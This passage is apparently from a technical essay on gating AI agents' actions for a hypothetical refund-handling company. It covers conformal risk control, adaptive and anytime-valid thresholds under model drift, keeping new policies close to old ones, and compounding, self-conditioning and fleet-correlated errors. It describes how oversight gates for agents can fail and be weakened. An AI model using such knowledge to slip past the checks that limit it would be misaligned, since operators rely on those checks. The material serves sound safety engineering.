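Dividing a cap among roles also divides the calibration data, leaving fewer labelled cases for each role. In Rahman and colleagues' tests, each calibration set contained only 0 to 22 credentials. With 22 labelled cases, the lowest cap that conformal risk control can certify is 1/23, or about 4.3%. Certifying a 1% limit with 95% confidence would take about 300 credential fields, but the researchers had only about 91 from all six models combined.

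They therefore pooled credentials with targets and commands, and certified the group at 1%. They saw no credential violations, but the certificate covers only the group's average, so the limit for credentials alone is again a/p. If credentials were 5% of the group, a 1% cap would permit violations in up to 20% of them. Google's engineers have the same difficulty with customers who send very few requests. One failure is a large share of such a customer's total, so measured availability is either 100% or very low.

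The company's delay depends on how often an action occurs. If its agents propose ten account closures a day, it can collect the 299 error-free cases it needs for a 1% limit in about a month. If they delete a large batch of old records once a month, collecting that many cases takes about 25 years.

Very severe harm creates a separate problem, even when the company has plenty of data. To cap average harm, the company adds up past harm instead of past errors, and the 1 that the conformal formula adds for the next case becomes the largest possible loss, B:

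(total past harm let through + B) / (n + 1) ≤ cap

Suppose the company wants average harm below $4 per proposed action. If the worst mistake costs $400, the company needs at least 99 labelled actions. If an agent could also publish the customer database, at a cost of $2 million, B rises to that amount and the company needs at least 499,999 labelled actions. Labelling them would cost about $2 million. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) points out that the standard method uses the same B for every threshold, although the largest possible loss may be much smaller under a strict threshold.

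The company can reduce B itself, and so the cost of certifying the remaining actions, by making the worst action impossible. If the agents cannot publish the database, and the next worst mistake is a $20,000 account closure, the minimum falls to 4,999 labelled actions, at a cost of about $20,000.

As a role's cap approaches zero, Rahman and colleagues' rule blocks every field that the detector flags, but values that the detector misses still get through, so a cap of zero is not a prohibition. The company can prevent an agent from choosing the wrong credential by having ordinary software fill in that field instead.

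The company sometimes needs to take actions such as closing an account, so instead of prohibiting them it can require a review every time, whatever the confidence score. These actions are rare, which makes certification slow but also keeps the cost of review low. Reviewing ten closures a day costs $40, and the company could easily afford to have two people spend an hour on a monthly deletion. Anthropic found that 0.8% of its customers' tool calls were irreversible. At that rate, 80 of the company's 10,000 daily actions would be irreversible, and reviewing them all would take 80 minutes and cost $320.

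Some developers already work this way. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of how developers handle the risks of agents, seven of 35 participants required users to confirm, approve or revise agents' actions. One participant's agent asked for confirmation before running a function that deleted a policy. Another participant designed the agent so that "whatever the agent does can be undone", which means its actions don't need a fixed rule. The study found that such controls narrowed what agents could do, made them less flexible or required more human oversight.

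An agent can also avoid some irreversible actions when it plans. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) describes a system that scores each possible sequence of tools, adding a penalty of 0 for a low-risk tool, 1 for a medium-risk one and 4 for a high-risk one. If a search followed by a read would achieve the same goal as a single deletion, the system ranks the two-step plan higher. High-risk tools must also pass a separate authorization check.

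Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) argue in *SAFETY SENTRY* that safeguards that work by category interrupt people over routine actions and so train them to approve the most important alerts without checking them. Their model judges each action in context and decides whether to execute it, ask the user or refuse. The objection is strong against a rule that sends every refund to a reviewer, because reviewers would see thousands of correct refunds a day, but much weaker against a rule for ten account closures. The company can use a model like theirs for refunds and emails, where mistakes are frequent enough to measure and easy enough to correct, and keep mandatory review for the closures.

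## Keeping the guarantee when the agent and its work change

Suppose the company sets its cut-off in March from 999 labelled actions, with a 1% cap on the joint error rate. In April it switches to a new model that makes as many mistakes as the old one but gives them higher confidence scores. Now 25 of every 1,000 proposals are both wrong and above the cut-off, so the joint error rate is 2.5%, even though the cut-off hasn't changed. The guarantee doesn't cover April's actions because they aren't exchangeable with March's.

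A new model is only one way this can happen. A new tool lets the agent take actions that the labelled sample never contained, and a new group of customers may word their requests differently. The agent's own actions can also change the cases it handles later. If agents approve doubtful refunds readily, more people will ask for them, and an agent that merges two customer records will work from the merged record the next day. Some agents also keep learning after deployment. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, describe a question-answering model that a hospital retrains every week on its own cases, so the model's behavior changes by design.

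If the mix of requests changes but nothing else does, the company can give more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) notes two conditions for this method. The same request must still have the same chance of each outcome, and the company must know, or estimate very accurately, how much the frequency of each kind of request has changed. A model update breaks the first condition because the new model may answer the same request differently.

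A planned update is easier to handle than an unannounced change. Before the switch, the company can run the new model on recorded requests without executing anything, label a fresh sample of its proposals and set a new cut-off.

### Fourteen misses in sixteen transfers

Kotte tested confidence thresholds on data they weren't set for, without recalibrating them. For models that find names in text, the thresholds were set on news articles and tested on social media posts or Wikipedia. For models that answer questions, they were set on trivia questions and tested on questions people had typed into Google. The cap on selective risk was 10%. The fixed conformal threshold failed to meet the cap in 14 of 16 combinations of model and transfer, and in the other two the gate released almost nothing. An adaptive threshold, which changes after each outcome, also failed in 14 of 16 at all seven step sizes.

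These results are weaker evidence about the effect of change than the count suggests. The models' average loss on the new data was between 40% and 84%. By the formula for minimum escalation, even a gate with a perfect confidence score would have had to escalate a third of the outputs in the easiest case and about four-fifths in the hardest. The thresholds weren't reliable before the move either. In Kotte's tables, no method could certify any configuration for finding names or answering questions at a 10% cap, even on data like the calibration data.

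The adaptive results are even weaker evidence. The update rule printed in the paper lowers the threshold after an error, which lets more outputs through, while the method it is based on does the opposite. The results seem to come from the printed version. On social media posts, the adaptive gate for the smallest model released 99% of outputs with an average loss of 53%. A gate that tightened after errors could not have kept doing that for long. Kotte also reports that, under slower change, adaptation cut the number of settings that exceeded their cap from 15 of 25 to one. But the printed rule tightens the gate when losses are low, so it could have met those caps by releasing very little.

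### Moving the threshold after each outcome

Gibbs and Candès developed adaptive conformal inference for predicted ranges. After each case, it changes the error level used to set the next range:

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here α is the error rate the user wants, α_t is the level in use for case t, err_t is 1 if the range missed the true value and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. A miss lowers the level, which makes the next range wider.

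The equivalent rule for a gate raises the cut-off after an error:

new cut-off = old cut-off + γ(err − cap)

In this version, err is 1 if the gate executed a wrong action, and 0 if the action was right or the gate escalated it. With a 1% cap and the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, an error raises the cut-off by 0.00495 and any other outcome lowers it by 0.00005. It therefore takes 99 actions without an error to bring the cut-off back down after one error.

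That ratio keeps the long-run average near the cap. If the cut-off ends the month where it began, exactly one action in 100 was an error. If it ends higher, there were more errors, but the excess is only the rise in the cut-off divided by γ. The rise is limited, because no action scores above 1, so once the cut-off passes 1 the gate executes nothing and can't make another error. Over T actions,

error rate ≤ cap + (1 + γ − starting cut-off)/(γT)

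This holds for any sequence of actions, exchangeable or not. The company should also stop the cut-off from falling below 0. Otherwise a long run without errors would push it so low that it would take hundreds of errors to bring it back up.

With a starting cut-off of 0.80, the formula allows 41 errors on top of the 1%. Spread over the 280,000 actions of a four-week period, they add only 0.015 percentage points to the error rate, but they can all occur at the start. If a faulty update makes every action wrong but gives each a very high score, the gate executes 41 wrong actions in a row before it closes, which takes about six minutes. If a run of easy actions had already lowered the cut-off to 0, it would execute 203. The long-run average would be close to 1% in both cases. Gibbs and Candès argue that their bound is about as tight as possible for the period just after the start, unless the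 starting level is known to be good.

A larger step size shortens the bad stretch but makes the gate unstable. At a step size of 0.05, five errors would close the gate if the cut-off started at 0.80, but each error would move the cut-off by about 0.05. A very small step size makes the method behave like a fixed threshold.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily swings in share prices, with ranges meant to be right 90% of the time. They show results for four stocks, chosen from 12 because a fixed level clearly failed on them. The adaptive ranges were right close to 90% of the time over moving two-year windows, even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

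A gate's joint error rate, the share of all actions that are both executed and wrong, stays near the cap. Escalated actions count toward the total but never as errors, so selective risk, the error rate among executed actions, can be several times higher if the gate executes few actions.

### Outcomes nobody sees

A share price forecast can be checked against the true price the next day, whatever range it predicted, but whether a gate's decision can be checked often depends on what it decided. Reviewers judge the actions that the gate escalates, but an executed action goes unchecked unless a customer complains or an auditor happens to pick it. In other systems, people see the results of executed actions but never learn whether the ones held back would have been fine.

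The adaptive rule undercounts errors when outcomes are missing. If only half of all errors are found, the rule keeps the recorded error rate near 1% while the true rate is near 2%. Late outcomes also prolong the early period when the error rate is too high. If it takes a day to find errors, the gate can execute up to 10,000 actions at the old cut-off before the first correction.

Kotte proves that if conditions can change in any way, a gate that gets feedback only on the outputs it releases can't guarantee that its error rate will stay under the cap at every moment unless it releases nothing. In the proof, an adversary waits for the first release and makes it wrong, which puts the error rate at 100%. Kotte's remedy is full feedback, meaning a verdict on every output, including those the gate holds back.

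Full feedback is a remedy only if change is slow enough for recent outputs to be a guide to the next one. Without that assumption, the same adversary would still defeat the gate, because the verdict on an output arrives after the gate has released it. When change is slow enough, full feedback makes it possible to check whether a looser cut-off would be safe without trying it on customers.

Kotte also tested a gate with full feedback on the 16 transfers. With a 10% cap, it released nothing and so never exceeded the cap. With a 40% cap, it released 56% of the outputs on one transfer from news to social media and stayed within the cap.

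### Certifying a threshold while the agent works

Khosravi and Huo's gate, Conformal Selective Acting, uses full feedback to decide when a cut-off is safe. Its test is anytime-valid, so the guarantee holds at every moment of the stream at once, however often anyone checks the results. If the company instead repeated an ordinary test with a 5% error rate every day and stopped at the first pass, it would approve an unsafe cut-off much more than 5% of the time.

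The method resembles the betting calculation that Kotte used on stored data. Each candidate cut-off has a running wealth that starts at 1. Every action that scores above the cut-off is a bet that the action is right, even if the gate isn't yet executing such actions. With a 5% cap and a bet of 0.5, the wealth changes as follows:

- A correct action multiplies it by 1 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 1.025.
- An error multiplies it by 1 − 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.525.

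The gate certifies the cut-off once its wealth passes 1/d, where d is the accepted chance of certifying an unsafe one. With d = 0.05, the wealth has to reach 20. If there are no errors, that takes

ln 20 / ln 1.025 ≈ 121.3

so 122 correct actions are enough. Each error costs about 26 more, because it takes 26 correct actions to win back what one error loses.

The test is valid because wealth can't grow on average when the cut-off is unsafe. If exactly 5% of the actions are wrong, the average multiplier is 0.95 × 1.025 + 0.05 × 0.525 = 1, and if more are wrong it is below 1. By Ville's inequality, wealth that starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20.

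A safe cut-off can still take a long time to certify:

| True error rate above the cut-off | Typical number of actions to certify it |
|---|---|
| 0% | 122 |
| 1% | 170 |
| 2% | 260 |
| 3% | 650 |
| 4% | Wealth tends to shrink |

At a 4% error rate, a bet of 0.5 is too large, but a bet of 0.2 would succeed after roughly 2,700 actions. Khosravi and Huo's gate adjusts the bet to the record so far, then executes actions that score above the most permissive certified cut-off. The wealth required rises with the number of cut-offs tested. With 15 candidates, it is 600 instead of 20, which takes 260 correct actions in a row. The company's 1% cap also requires more evidence. With a single candidate and a bet of 0.5, it takes 601 correct actions, and each error adds about 137 to that number.

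### How the gate performed

Khosravi and Huo replayed recorded answers from eight sets of questions in medicine, law, finance, science and mathematics. None of the 480 replayed streams counted as exceeding its cap, but many released nothing. The paper's main example is a hospital whose contract caps errors at 5% of released answers, yet at that cap the gate released no answers on any of the four medical sets. It released answers only on a set of school mathematics problems. When the researchers chose a separate cap for each set, between 5% and 25%, the gate released 53% of answers on average.

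They also ran five tests in which they retrained the model between rounds. None of the 100 runs counted as a violation at the main caps, which ranged from 15% to 40%, and the gate released at least half of the answers in each test. However, they checked for violations only after the gate had released 500 answers, which could hide the kind of early cluster of failures that the paper says a hospital can't accept. In the mathematics test, with a 40% cap, the running error rate reached 57.7% in at least one run even after that point. This didn't count as a violation because the theorem limits the error rate only to the cap plus a margin that shrinks as more answers are released.

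In a separate test, the researchers rearranged the questions to imitate abrupt change, for example by putting the easy ones first. Their gate stayed under the cap in all 16 arrangements, but in nine of them it released no answers. A fixed conformal threshold exceeded the cap in four arrangements, and adaptive conformal inference exceeded it in 15. The comparison puts the adaptive method at a disadvantage because it was not designed to limit errors among released answers at every moment.

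All of these tests relied on a verifier, software that compared every answer with the known correct one, whether or not the gate had released it. The guarantee covers only errors that the verifier catches. Refunds have no answer key, so the company's verifier is a human reviewer. Khosravi and Huo show that checking a random share of actions keeps the test valid but proportionally lengthens the wait for a certificate. When they checked 10% of answers to mathematics problems, the first certificate took about 705 answers instead of 70. Six of 20 runs went over the cap, compared with one of 20 when they checked everything. The company audits about 107 actions a day, so it would need nearly six days to certify one cut-off at a 1% cap, if the auditors found no errors and every audited action scored above the cut-off.

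The guarantee also assumes limited drift. In the basic version a certificate is permanent, so if the agent later gets worse, the gate keeps using the old cut-off even after the wealth supporting it has fallen sharply. The theorem for this version requires that a cut-off, once safe, stays safe. This didn't fully hold in the researchers' own mathematics test, where the highest safe cut-off fell after three of seven rounds of retraining.

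A second version cancels every certificate on a fixed schedule and starts again. Within each period, it can tolerate a fall in the safe cut-off up to the gap between neighboring candidate cut-offs. Recertifying takes about 100 to 400 actions. For models that change often, Khosravi and Huo recommend periods of 200 to 500 actions, so the gate could be closed for much of each period.

### Keeping a new version close to the old one

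The company controls one source of change, which is how far a new version of its agent may depart from the old one. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) use this to limit risk before the new version acts. A policy here is the agent's rule for choosing actions, given as a probability for each action in each situation. The method starts with an old policy known to be safe and a new one that may perform better.

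Suppose the old version handled 1,000 disputes. It gave a full refund in 100 of them, two of which were wrong, and a partial refund in 900, three of which were wrong, for an error rate of 0.5%. The new version would give full refunds in 60% of disputes and partial refunds in 40%. Because it is six times as likely to give a full refund, each past error on a full refund is multiplied by 6 in the new version's estimate. Each error on a partial refund is multiplied by 40/90. The new version's estimated error rate is therefore (2 × 6 + 3 × 40/90)/1,000, or about 1.3%, which exceeds a 1% cap. A blend of the two versions that gives full refunds in a third of disputes has an estimated error rate of about 0.9%, which is under the cap.

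Conformal Policy Control finds such a blend by limiting the ratio between the new and old probabilities. A low limit keeps the blend close to the old policy, while a high one brings it close to the new policy. The method starts from the safe end and raises the limit only while every policy it has considered meets the cap, with an added margin for the unknown next case. Trying every limit and keeping the boldest one that looks safe would favor limits whose risk was underestimated by luck. The agent then draws proposed actions and rejects some at random, so that the ones it keeps follow the blended policy. This takes extra computation but no retraining.

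Prinster and colleagues tested the method on medical question answering, choosing which data to collect next, and designing biological molecules. In the design task, a moderate limit on risk improved the results because the system wasted fewer attempts on molecules that couldn't be made.

The guarantee covers changes caused by the agent's own choices. It assumes that the environment stays the same, so it wouldn't protect the company if customers began making different requests. It also requires the probability that each version gives to an action, which a model provider may not reveal. Finally, it doesn't cover actions the old version never took. If the new version has a tool for closing accounts and the old one had none, there are no past closures to reweight, so the company has to rely on review.

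### What a per-action threshold loses

The company's 99% confidence threshold is right only while the confidence score is accurate near that threshold. A change of model can make the score too high, and the gate then lets actions run without review even though they were worth a $4 review.

A per-action threshold does cope better than a conformal cut-off when customers send more difficult requests, provided the score remains accurate for each of them. The gate then escalates more actions and still chooses the cheaper option for each. A conformal cut-off could exceed its cap, because the company set it for the old mix of requests. But a score calibrated on one mix may not be accurate on another, so the company can't count on this advantage.

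When calibration fails, the threshold gives no sign of it. Suppose the gate executes 8,000 actions a day with an average score of 99.5%, which predicts 40 errors. After an update, accuracy falls to 98.5% and the agents make 120 errors a day, but the gate executes as many actions as before and the scores still predict 40 errors. A conformal threshold that the company set once and left alone has the same problem because it doesn't count errors after calibration either.

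An error budget requires counting errors. With a cap of 1% on 10,000 proposed actions a day, the limit is 100 errors, so 120 would exceed it. The accuracy of the count depends on how well the company searches for errors, but at 107 audits of executed actions a day, a week's audits would find about 11 errors instead of four. A company with a per-action threshold could run the same audits and compare the results with its scores, but the rule doesn't require it to.

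Such a company has one source of evidence that requires no extra reviews, because its reviewers already judge every action that scores just below the cut-off. Suppose actions that scored 98% used to be right 98% of the time, and reviewers now find that only 95% are right. Scores above the cut-off have probably become less reliable too, and the company should audit actions with those scores before it trusts the gate again.

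## How errors add up over long tasks and across a fleet

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, regardless of what happened before, the chance that it completes n steps without error is pⁿ. At 99.9% per step, only 37% of 1,000-step runs are free of error. For 99% of them to be error-free, the agent could make only about one error in 100,000 steps. The company's runs take only 20 actions each, but a joint error rate of 1% would still put at least one error into 18% of them.

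The same arithmetic gives the longest run that an agent can finish without error at a chosen success rate s:

number of steps = ln s / ln p

With p at 99.9%, an agent has an even chance of finishing 693 steps without error, but the run must be cut to 10 steps for that chance to reach 99%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the formula to show how much small gains in accuracy can matter. An agent that improves from 99% to 99.9% per step can attempt runs ten times as long with the same chance of success. They state that the formula assumes every step has the same, independent chance of being right and the agent never recovers from a mistake.

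### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

An agent whose chance of failing stays the same throughout a task has a constant hazard rate. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggested that a constant hazard rate was enough to explain results from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models on tasks that people have also done. METR reports a model's 50% time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the task length, measured in human expert time, at which the model should succeed half the time.

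If an agent has a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, its 50% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time) works like a half-life. An agent that completes half of all 12-hour tasks completes a quarter of all 24-hour tasks, and its 99% horizon is 1/69 of its 50% horizon. Ord took this pattern to suggest that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

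In early 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person 12 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of METR's tasks. If its chance of success halves with every 12 hours of task length, it would reach 99% success only on tasks that take a person about 10 minutes.

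Ord abandoned the constant hazard rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The new evidence came from fitting METR's data with a Weibull curve, which gives the chance of completing a task of length t as exp(−(t/s)^k). The parameter s sets the time scale. The hazard falls during the task if k is below 1, stays constant if k = 1, and rises if k is above 1. Estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for AI models and came to about 0.37 for people.

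For a given 50% horizon, a falling hazard raises the success rate on very long tasks but lowers it on short ones. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the 99% horizon is 10 minutes if the hazard is constant but 37 seconds if k is 0.6. Another curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that nobody knows which curve is right, so a company can't use a published time horizon to work out which tasks an agent will complete 99% of the time.

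METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), came out in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that it added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. Longer tasks help measure a strong model's 50% horizon, but measuring 99% reliability takes many tasks that the model almost always completes.

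*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that these curves can't establish that the hazard falls within a task, because they compare different tasks of different lengths. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of failing in each hour of a hard task and a 1% chance in each hour of an easy one, and half the tasks of each length are hard. It completes 74.5% of one-hour tasks, 61.5% of two-hour tasks and 54.8% of three-hour tasks. The apparent hazard falls from 25.5% in the first hour to 17% in the second and 11% in the third, although the hazard within each task is constant.

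In Zhao's model, a fitted Weibull k of 0.6 shows only that the true k within a task is at least 0.6, so the hazard could be rising. The agent's success so far is therefore not a good reason for the company to loosen its gate late in a run.

### The same step in a longer task

The formula pⁿ also assumes that a step is as easy in a long task as in a short one. Zhao tested this with chains of small calculations, in which a 24-step task was the first half of a 48-step task. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when another 24 followed. For a second model, gpt-oss-20b, success on the shared steps fell by 31.5 percentage points when the task grew from 48 steps to 96.

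Longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the drop on the first model and about half of it on the second. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half of a long task as a new task, starting from the correct halfway value, its error rate returned to roughly that of a short task.

These experiments tested small open models on arithmetic, not agents issuing refunds. If agents behave similarly, a company that measures its error rate on 20-action runs will underestimate the errors in 200-action runs. Breaking a long run into short ones would then help, provided someone checks the result of each short run before the next one uses it.

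### Mistakes that follow mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested whether errors in an agent's own history cause more errors. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers and asked them to keep a running total, adding one word's number per turn. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

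The researchers then made a chosen share of the earlier totals in the conversation wrong, and measured whether the model added the next number correctly to whatever total it had. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Larger models were just as prone to it, but Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering were not, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Removing old turns from the prompt also reduced the effect, while telling the model to check its work didn't fully solve it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of where agents' errors enter and which controls stop them, rates as moderate the evidence that errors make later errors more likely.

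Self-conditioning begins only after a run's first error, so it adds errors to runs that already have one but can't change the share of runs that are clean. Stopping a run at its first known mistake may therefore prevent several more, and starting a fresh run with the mistake removed from its history is safer than telling the agent to carry on.

Errors add up more slowly when an agent can recover from them. If it notices and reverses nine of every ten errors before they do harm, an error rate of one in 1,000 has the effect of one in 10,000. Then 90% of 1,000-step runs would end without lasting damage, instead of 37%. But *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), which had people mark the first mistake in runs of 20 to 200 steps, found that this mistake determined the run's outcome. That fits the assumption of no recovery fairly well.

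Trying to recover can also do damage. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that agents restored after an interruption repeat actions they have already taken, including payments. In recovery tests, half or more of simple retries had duplicate effects. An agent that restarts a refund without checking whether the money was already sent may pay the customer twice.

### Voting on every step

A system can also catch errors before they take effect by asking a model for each step several times. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

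Their system, MAKER, uses a separate model call for each move. The call sees only the strategy, the previous move and the current position, so earlier mistakes can't build up in the prompt. MAKER keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is independently right with probability p and there is a single rival answer, the chance of choosing the right move is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

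If p is 99.9%, a lead of two votes reduces the error rate from one in 1,000 to about one in a million, so 99.9% of 1,000-step runs would be free of errors. A lead of three reduces it to about one in a billion. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the cost per step rises slowly as tasks get longer. MAKER made every move correctly using a lead of three and GPT-4.1 mini, a small, inexpensive model.

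The formula depends on the votes being independent. In a preliminary test, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled moves, and it never got the same move wrong both times. But in the full task, it repeatedly got some moves wrong, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. MAKER reduces these repeated errors by discarding answers that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since both often accompany flawed reasoning.

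On another puzzle, the errors were far from independent. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested step-by-step voting on Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. The model o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves but was wrong more than half the time on a few hard ones. On such a move, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. If the right answer gets 40% of the votes and a single wrong one gets 60%, voting until one answer leads by three picks the right move 23% of the time, and voting until one leads by ten picks it less than 2% of the time. With 12 pieces of each color, a game of only 168 moves, voting solved the puzzle in 16% of attempts.

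LEAD, Pushkin and Abbé's own system, accepts a move at once if all the votes agree. Otherwise, it has the model work out the next eight moves from the current and previous positions, so that a wrong move may lead to a visible contradiction. This raised success on the same puzzle to 56%. The hard moves differed considerably from one model to another, so a vote between different models might have caught some of the errors on them.

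The company could use voting on proposed refunds, since no refund is issued until after the vote. But its agents aren't given a strategy to follow, and a refund may depend on an ambiguous policy that every copy of the model misreads in the same way. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) raises the same objection to majority voting in general, that agents with correlated errors can agree on an invented answer. Voting removes random slips, but the company still needs reviewers or a different kind of check to catch shared misunderstandings.

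### Dividing a run's budget among its steps

A company can limit failed runs by setting a maximum error rate for a run and dividing it among the steps. The chance of at least one error in a run is at most the sum of the chances at each step, whether or not the errors are independent. This result is called the union bound. If the shares add up to 1% and each step stays within its share, at most 1% of runs contain an error.

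Suppose the company starts using runs of 100 actions. In each run, 95 actions are routine, with a 0.005% chance of being wrong, and five are riskier, with a 0.1% chance. An equal split allows each action 0.01%, so the gate executes the routine actions and sends the five risky ones to a reviewer. An unequal split can fit the same 1% to the actual risks:

| Split | Each routine action | Each risky action | Total | Reviews per run |
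|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% | 5 |
| Unequal | 0.005% | 0.105% | 1% | 0 |

At $4 per review, the equal split costs $20 per run in reviews. If an error costs $400, each review avoids an expected loss of only 40 cents. The equal split also leaves more than half of the run's error budget unused, because the routine actions need only 0.475% in total.

The same problem arises in chance-constrained planning, where engineers plan vehicle routes under a limit on the overall chance of a crash. In 2008, Ono and Williams proposed a method that divides the risk among the steps, finds the best plan under that division, then moves unused risk to the steps where it would improve the plan. A vehicle might use most of its allowed risk passing through one narrow gap and almost none on open ground.

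The unequal split is correct in this example only because every error costs the same. If the five risky actions were account closures, where an error costs $20,000, the gate should escalate all five and leave the whole 1% budget for the routine actions. If each of the five had a 2% chance of being wrong, letting even one through would exceed the whole 1% budget.

Small shares are also hard to verify. At 0.01%, the company would need about 30,000 audits that find no errors, or at least 9,999 labelled actions for conformal calibration. The union bound can also be far too conservative when errors cluster. In the opening example of 40 errors a day, the bound is 8% of runs even when only 0.8% contain an error.

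### Calibrating whole runs

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, avoid dividing the budget by applying conformal risk control to complete runs. Each step gets a risk score from 0 to 1, based for example on whether a retrieved document supports the answer or whether a tool returned an error. The method combines the scores S₁, S₂ and so on into one score for the run:

run score = 1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂)…(1 − S_T)

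A run scores high if it has one bad step or many slightly doubtful ones. For example, twenty steps that each score 0.02 give a run score of 0.33. To calibrate the gate, people or software label past runs as failed if any step failed, and the usual conformal formula then sets the highest run score the gate may accept.

The guarantee doesn't require the steps in a run to be independent, although the formula for the run score looks like one for independent steps. A wrong search result in step 3 may cause a wrong refund in step 12, but the calculation uses only one score and one label for the whole run. The proof requires only that whole runs be exchangeable. It would fail if, for example, one run changed customer records that the next run relied on.

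Opoku and Banahene prove that checking only the final answer can miss much of the risk. A gate can accept runs with a bad final answer and runs with a good final answer but an earlier failure, and the risk is the combined share of all runs that fall into these two groups. Suppose the company's gate accepts 800 of 1,000 runs. Eight of those end with a wrong message to the customer, and another 40 end with a correct message after the agent has changed the wrong customer's record. Checking only the messages gives a failure rate of 0.8% of all runs, but counting both groups gives 4.8%.

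They tested the method on tasks that became harder partway through, with a cap of 8%. In the most realistic test, a program searched public text passages, sometimes used a counting tool and then answered a question. These are the results after the change:

| What the gate scored | Failed and accepted, share of all runs | Runs stopped or escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 35.5% | 56.4% |
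| Whole run, fixed calibration | 22.9% | Not stated |
| Whole run, calibration adapted to the change | 5.5% | 86.4% |

Scoring the whole run was not enough by itself, since the fixed version also went well over the 8% cap. The version that met the cap gave more weight to similar past runs and became more cautious when it had few of them. It still stopped most runs, but retrieval failed in 91.4% of the tasks, so any gate had to stop at least 83.4% of them to meet the cap. By the paper's definitions, the cap applies to the share of all runs that are both accepted and failed. The gate could therefore meet it even though about 40% of the runs it accepted had failed, because it accepted only 13.6% of runs.

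In four simpler tests, final-answer calibration let through failures in 10% to 32% of all runs, while whole-run calibration, whether fixed or adapted, let them through in at most 1.3%. All these tests used simulations or simple programs rather than commercial language models, so they are better evidence that the blind spot exists than of how well the method would work for the company.

A gate that judges complete runs also acts too late to stop the refund in step 12. The method includes an alarm that can stop a run earlier, but its theorem only limits false alarms and doesn't guarantee that the alarm will sound before harm occurs. The calibration also counts a stopped run as harmless, even if the agent had already done something wrong. Whole-run calibration suits work that nobody relies on until the end, such as a draft report or a set of changes to a test copy of a database. For payments,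 the company still has to judge each action before it happens.

Labelling whole runs also costs more. Checking 999 runs of 20 actions costs the company about $80,000, twenty times as much as checking 999 single actions. The gap is smaller when both methods must meet the same limit on errors per run. To keep errors below 1% of runs by dividing that limit equally among the 20 actions, the company would need a cap of 0.05% per action and at least 1,999 labelled actions. Using whole runs, it would need at least 99 labelled runs, or 1,980 actions.

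### When a fleet fails together

Errors can also share a cause across runs, because a fleet usually consists of many copies of one model with the same instructions and tools. Suppose the company's 10,000 daily actions fall into ten batches of 1,000, and every action in a batch depends on the same reading of a refund policy. If each batch has a 0.1% chance of being entirely wrong, the company should expect 10 errors a day, exactly as if each action had its own 0.1% chance. The days look very different:

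| | Independent errors | Batches that fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Average errors a day | 10 | 10 |
| Days without an error | 1 in 22,000 | 99 in 100 |
| A bad day | 20 or more errors, 1 day in 290 | 1,000 or more errors, 1 day in 100 |
| 28-day periods that exceed a budget of 280 | About half | About a quarter |

In about three quarters of 28-day periods, the company with batches would see no errors and might give its agents more freedom. In the rest, a single failure would use more than three and a half times the budget. A burn-rate alarm would help only if someone found the first errors before the rest of the batch had run.

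Audit results are misleading in the same way. Earlier, about 3,000 audited actions without an error were enough to show an error rate below 0.1%, but that calculation assumed independent errors. Here, 3,000 actions sampled from the same 28 days come from only 280 batches. To reach the same confidence, the company would need to sample about 3,000 batches, which would take 300 days.

A per-action threshold can't detect the danger either. Each action has a 99.9% chance of being right, so a calibrated score is correct and every action passes a 99% cut-off. The expected loss is also correct, but the scores don't show that a thousand of these actions share a single risk and would all fail together.

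Real failures are rarely so complete, but copies of a model do tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian, who found that when the same model repeatedly attempted the same METR task, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If the attempts had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. Using several models reduces the overlap but doesn't remove it, as in the debates where three models settled on the same wrong answer.

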